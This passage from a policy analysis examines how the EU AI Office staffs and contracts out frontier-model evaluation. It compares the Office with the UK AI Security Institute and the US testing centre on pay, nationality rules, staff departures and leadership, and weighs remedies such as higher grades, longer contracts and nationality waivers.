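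The tender does little to increase the total number of evaluators. Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, and the same names recur. FAR.AI works on two of the lots. LNE, which has a role in the cyber contract, is also one of the four bodies behind France's institute. SecureBio developed biological tests for the US government before it won the EU contract. GovAI is a subcontractor on the first lot and also wrote a white paper that the Commission cites as an example of embedded evaluation. Some overlap is normal in a young field, and an organisation can hire more people when it wins more work, but until it does, a government that buys its time may be taking it from another government.

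Overlap also makes independence harder to judge. The Office wants the evaluators that companies hire to be free of those companies' financial influence. If it applied the same standard to its own contractors, it would have to examine whether Capgemini, a consultancy that helps businesses adopt AI, depends on any of the companies whose models it assesses. SaferAI comments publicly on enforcement of the AI Act while working under an Office contract. The contract work may make its staff better informed, but readers should know about it when they weigh SaferAI's views on the Office.

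The AI Office can lose know-how when a contract ends. Technopolis will finish at the end of 2028, and work on the first lot will probably end a few months later. The Commission will keep the tests, but tests soon become outdated, and the people who know why they chose a threshold or why the software fails on some models will be working for other clients. A contract agent who joins in 2027, by contrast, can stay until 2033. The Office would lose less know-how if its own engineers ran the tests alongside the contractors from the beginning, but those engineers would then have less time for other work.

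Managing the contracts takes technical staff, who have to prepare workshops, comment on scenarios and check the tests that arrive. If each lot took half of one person's week, six lots would occupy three people full-time, at most a seventh of the 21 or more with technical backgrounds. Their work would allow the Office to draw on about 15 outside specialists, which is a good use of their time. If nobody were free to do it, the Office would have to accept whatever the contractors delivered.

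The Commission could lose a case if it checks a contractor's work poorly. For example, a contractor might find that a model can break into company networks, and the Commission might ask the provider to restrict the model. The provider's experts could reply that the practice networks had no defenders, that the contractor counted partial successes as full ones, and that the threshold came from a workshop two years earlier. The contractor can explain what it did, but the Commission has to decide whether the objections are right and defend its decision before the Court of Justice. To do that, it needs officials who understand the test as well as the contractor does.

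## The British and American comparison, and what it implies for proposed remedies

The British government has already built the kind of team that the AI Office would need to check its contractors' work. The UK AI Security Institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. By June 2026 it counted more than 100 technical staff, while the AI Safety unit in Brussels had at least 21 people with technical backgrounds. Other countries are starting to treat the institute as a model, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times feature published in The Star.

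The British institute pays its specialists more than ordinary civil servants and can hire them from almost any country, while the Commission does neither. These differences may help explain the Commission's difficulties, but the comparison doesn't establish that, because the two bodies differ in many other ways. The American testing centre has lost staff even though it works in English in the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

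### How the British institute pays

The AI Security Institute pays the ordinary civil service base salary plus a technical allowance. Its September 2026 advert, *Misuse Red Team*, for researchers and engineers who attack the safeguards of leading models, lists five levels. The last column of the table gives estimated take-home pay for a single person at the bottom of each band, after British income tax, national insurance and a pension contribution of 5% to 7% of base salary, converted at €1.15 to the pound.

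| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total | Take-home pay (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | €54,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | €67,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | €79,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | €87,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | €98,000 |

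The Polish engineer in the earlier example would take home about €57,000 at the AI Office, slightly more than a new Level 3 recruit in London, where rents are also higher. Pay rises more with experience at the British institute. On the European Defence Agency's scale, an engineer with 15 years' experience would start on the same €57,000, while the British institute could offer her Level 5 and about €79,000. A Belgian engineer would take home less in Brussels, about €47,000, because she would get no expatriation allowance.

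The allowance makes up between two-fifths and half of total pay. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so the institute can pay an outstanding researcher £10,000 or £20,000 more without raising their base salary. It justifies the special rates by saying that these jobs need deep expertise in advanced AI and so fall outside the civil service's pay framework for digital specialists.

Special pay does not automatically keep up with prices. A 2025 advert on Jobijoba, *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist*, lists the same total pay but lower base salaries. At Level 5, for example, the base has since risen by £5,815 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount. The employee gains only a larger pension contribution, worth about £1,700 more a year, because the institute pays 28.97% of the base salary into the pension.

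### Whom it can hire

The British civil service also has nationality rules, but the AI Security Institute relaxes them for technical staff. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Policy and operations staff must meet the normal conditions, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship or settled status. The Indian researcher at a Paris laboratory who cannot apply to the AI Office could therefore apply for a technical job at the institute.

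Security vetting limits this openness. Of the three clearance levels, the lower two usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. Not every job needs clearance, but in its red-team advert the institute strongly prefers people who are eligible for the lowest level. One research job on chemical and biological risks required the highest, which the institute described as "largely restricted to UK nationals" (IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*). GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that slow vetting can also prevent experts who have not lived in Britain for long from sharing what they know in classified settings, and that rigid promotion rules frustrate staff.

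Technical applicants submit a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests such as a coding exercise, and have two to four interviews. This process does not clearly have fewer steps than the one in Brussels, but the tests measure what the job requires. In late November 2026 the institute had no technical vacancies. It may have filled its posts or reached the limit of its budget.

### Departures from London

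Higher pay has not kept the institute's leaders. Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind to join the institute and became its chief scientist, announced in *Reflections on AISI* in 2026 that he was leaving for family reasons, moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area and starting a non-profit. He called the institute his favourite job to date. By November 2025 Yarin Gal, a professor, had also left his post as research director, and Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had replaced Oliver Ilott as director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont was still interim director in June 2026, so the institute, like the EU AI Office, has struggled to secure permanent leadership.

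Researchers from the British institute's alignment team and the research group Timaeus founded a non-profit, Sequent. Sequent then received $160 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. That is about twice the institute's annual budget, although the grant presumably covers several years. Governments now have to compete with well-funded charities as well as companies for researchers.

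A few prominent departures from a staff of 250 are weak evidence about overall turnover. But they suggest that matching British salaries would not stop senior evaluators from leaving the AI Office, since people who already earned those salaries left for other reasons.

### The American centre

The US body is a division of the Commerce Department. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The British budget is therefore about $80 million, or roughly £60 million.

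The Japanese institute put the American staff at about 60. If that is still right, the American centre has about $167,000 per person for salaries, computing and everything else, compared with about $320,000 at the British institute. Buying computing power out of the American budget would leave little for salaries that compete with those of nearby AI companies.

The US government hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute now fills in. The centre has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress its findings. Others hope that closeness to the president will bring it more money. OpenAI, whose models the centre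 is supposed to test, has asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding.

Brussels, a second-language requirement and an EU salary table cannot explain any of this. The American case shows that a testing body can lose people even in the most favourable labour market in the world when its leaders change every few months. It is weaker evidence about recruiting evaluators, because the Associated Press does not describe unfilled engineering posts or candidates who turned them down, and a dismissal after a few days is a political event.

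The AI Office has some protection against this kind of instability because the AI Act gives it duties that a new commissioner cannot cancel. The British and American bodies have depended on the support of the government in power.

### What the comparison can separate

| | AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 145 | About 250 in August 2025 | About 60, by the Japanese institute's count |
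| Technical staff | At least 21 in the AI Safety unit | More than 100 | – |
| Money | €46.5 million at the start | £100 million at the start; about £60 million a year | $10 million a year |
| Language requirement | Two EU languages | English | English |
| Power to fine model providers | Yes | No | No |

The British and American bodies both work in English and neither can fine a company, yet the British one is about four times the size of the American one. Working in English and having no enforcement powers are therefore not enough to build a large team. The clearest differences between the two are money and political support. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, told Transformer that its freedom from much of the normal bureaucracy let it work like "great startups within government". Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI, also advises the prime minister on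 AI.

It is much harder to say how much each British advantage contributed, because the government combined a large budget, high salaries, open recruitment and well-known researchers from the start, and each probably made the others more effective. A researcher who wanted to work with Irving might have accepted a salary of £105,000, but Irving might not have come to an institute that could not pay his colleagues well.

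Headcount also depends on how many posts a government creates. The Commission recruited 27 technology specialists in 2024, and the British government was paying for more than three times as many technical staff by the following summer. Even if both had filled every post easily, the British team would have been much larger.

The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the work itself from that of pay, because no body combines British pay with the AI Office's powers. Risto Uuk told Transformer that many people at the British institute can focus entirely on advanced models without being part of a regulatory system. The institute advertises early access to several companies' unreleased models and the chance to publish research, while an evaluator in Brussels may have to wait months for access and then write up the result for a court case. Some researchers would choose the British job at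 the same salary.

London is similarly difficult to judge, because its many AI employers attract engineers to the city but also give them other places to work. Irving's return to California shows that even London loses people to the Bay Area.

The best way to test the effect of the nationality rule is to compare posts within the British institute. Its posts with the highest clearance are largely limited to UK nationals, while most of its technical posts are open to nearly all nationalities, under the same management and on the same salary scale. If the restricted posts drew far fewer qualified applicants or stayed empty longer, the restriction would be a likely cause. But biologists who can work with secret material may be scarce for reasons unrelated to citizenship.

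### Higher pay

Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain wants the AI Office to have competitive salaries, secure contracts and direct lines of communication, according to ot.gr. The third idea is the cheapest, and the British institute advertises its own "direct lines" to the prime minister's office. Letting a small technical team reach the commissioner without passing every memo up the hierarchy may make the job more attractive, and the Commission would not need a new law to do it.

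The Commission could raise evaluators' pay by recruiting them into higher grades, though it would probably have to revise its own grading rules. An evaluator who started in grade 18 instead of grade 14 would earn about €99,000 a year instead of €60,000. As a temporary agent in grade AD9, she would earn €121,000, which is almost exactly the £105,000 at the bottom of the British Level 5, and she would pay less tax than her British counterpart.

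Paying 20 evaluators at AD9 instead of grade 14 would cost an extra €1.2 million a year in basic salary, well under half the annual cost of the Office's technical-assistance contracts. Getting the budget authorities to approve 20 more temporary posts would be harder than finding the money.

An allowance on the British model would need Parliament and the Council to amend the Staff Regulations. In 2025 the Commission's head of human resources told staff representatives that there would be no further reform, according to Renouveau & Démocratie (2025), a staff union that complained the assurance was not in writing. The unions have reason to be wary, because after the last major amendment, in 2014, the EU cut its workforce by 5%, froze salaries and pensions and hired more temporary staff, according to Joshua Poggianti's *Reforming the European Commission’s civil service as a case of institutional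 adaptation*, published in Encompass. Governments that agreed to pay AI evaluators more could demand savings on other staff in return.

The other objection concerns equal treatment. If only AI evaluators received an allowance, a security engineer at ENISA or a data scientist who enforces the Digital Services Act could ask why they earned less for similar work. Those teams might also lose people to the AI Office. Higher starting grades raise a milder form of the same objection, because managers can justify each one by experience.

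The British pay scale suggests limiting any pay increase to senior evaluators. A junior recruit from abroad already takes home about as much in Brussels as in London, so most of the money for a general rise would go to staff whose pay gap with London is smallest.

### More secure contracts

Staff unions and Pour Demain agree on this remedy. Farrell wants the AI Office to compete for specialists, while the unions want better prospects for all contract staff. The union U4U demands career prospects, mobility and a reasonable chance of permanent entry for temporary and contract staff. Union Syndicale (2026) wants internal competitions to continue for these staff, and argues that job security protects civil servants who have to refuse an improper request from a politician. That argument applies well to evaluators, since a finding against an American company could be politically inconvenient.

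The rules allow contract agents to enter internal competitions only in exceptional cases. The Commission could argue that enforcing the AI Act justifies an exception for the Office's contract agents, but those in other departments would want the same. According to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors warns against risk of excessive use*, contract staff made up 23% of the EU's 51,000 statutory employees in 2023, which is about 11,700 people.

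The Commission could offer first contracts of three years instead of one, which would cost less than creating permanent jobs. The six-year limit allows this, and recruits would qualify for the full installation allowance. Longer contracts would help people who have to move a family, and the Commission would still have the probation period as protection against a bad hire.

The Commission might move in the opposite direction. Renouveau & Démocratie objected to press reports that Catherine Day, a former secretary-general who chaired an outside review of the Commission's civil service, had questioned whether its jobs should be permanent. The review's final report, published on 26 October 2026, recommends improving the mix of permanent and temporary staff, according to Encompass. For the AI Office, that could mean either a way for temporary staff to become permanent or more use of short contracts.

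### Foreign evaluators and other cities

Nationality waivers are the only remedy on the list that the law already explicitly provides for. The Commission could follow the British rule, which opens technical posts to nearly everyone and reserves other posts for people who meet the usual conditions. It could announce that it would consider exceptions for technology specialists in the AI Safety unit, and keep the citizenship rule for legal officers and staff who propose fines.

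That division would answer only part of the objection that ended Fiona Scott Morton's appointment, because an engineer who runs a test does not decide the penalty. Model weights are among a company's most valuable secrets, and European governments may still not want a foreign national to handle evidence in a case against a company from the same country. Britain's restrictions on its most sensitive posts show that an employer open to foreigners faces this problem too. Waivers cost almost nothing, so the Commission could try them in one recruitment round and count the qualified foreign applicants.

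The British institute's staff can work in London or, where applicable, in government offices in Birmingham, Cardiff, Darlington, Edinburgh, Salford and Bristol. The Commission has offices in all 27 EU capitals, and Day's group wants to turn them into "essential strategic resources", according to Infobae's *Reducir agencias, abrir a externos altos cargos y más IA* (2026). The group did not have AI evaluators in mind, but space in the existing Paris office would be easier to find than a new building. At the official coefficient, ten grade-14 engineers would cost about €82,000 a year more in basic pay in Paris than in Brussels.

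Secure rooms for testing unreleased models would cost far more than that. A second site would also divide a unit of 36 or 37 people, some of whom already spend their time coordinating contractors. Remote work on company reports and public models is a more realistic start.

### Faster selection

The Commission controls most of the delay. It could advertise a specific evaluation job with a closing date, as the British institute does, instead of placing applicants in a database without a timetable. It could also replace the multiple-choice test with a coding exercise or a review of a flawed evaluation, although the rules on EPSO's role might limit how far it can go.

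Infobae reports that Day's group wants to open some senior management posts to outside candidates and make selection more flexible at other levels. Opening senior posts to outsiders would have been relevant when the AI Safety unit spent 18 months without a head. The group also wants the Commission to enforce its rule that senior officials change jobs every five years. That might bring in new people, but it could also remove a director who had learned how AI companies work.

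The group found that the Commission is too reluctant to take risks and that its culture penalises failed experiments more than inaction, according to EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026). The same habit would explain slow hiring, since a manager gets more blame for a bad appointment than for a vacancy. Faster hiring does have a drawback, because formal procedures protect candidates from favouritism and the Commission from complaints.

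The Commission could adopt most of the nine recommendations on its own, but Day said the group was not calling for immediate reforms and expected the next Commission to take the concrete decisions. The Commission describes the report as outside advice for its own review, and says Commissioner Piotr Serafin will present final recommendations by the end of 2026. Serafin has said that big structural decisions will depend on talks about the 2028–2034 budget, according to UA.News' *Advisers submit recommendations to European Commission on sweeping reform*. The review is therefore unlikely to change the terms for most of the 40 people the AI Office hopes to recruit in 2027.

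The group proposes an AI officer in every directorate-general, with responsibilities settled by mid-2027. These officers would oversee the Commission's own use of AI rather than test companies' models, but some of the same people could do either job, so the proposal may add to the competition for them.

### A separate agency

The EU could also move model evaluation into a separate agency, which could eventually give contract agents permanent contracts and be based in Paris or Amsterdam. The salary table and the nationality rule would still apply, because contract agents in agencies come under the same Conditions of Employment.

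This is a poor time to found a new agency. Parliament and the Council would have to pass a law, and Day's group wants to review the mandates of the 35 existing agencies, merge some of the agencies and close others. They already cost €3 billion a year and employ more than 15,000 people. Founding a new one would take years, during which the AI Office's engineers would not know who would employ them, and this would make it harder to recruit more.

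The British institute is part of a government department, but exemptions on pay and nationality give it more freedom in hiring. The Commission could give one unit some of the same freedom without creating a separate agency, by using higher grades, longer first contracts and the citizenship exception already in its rules.
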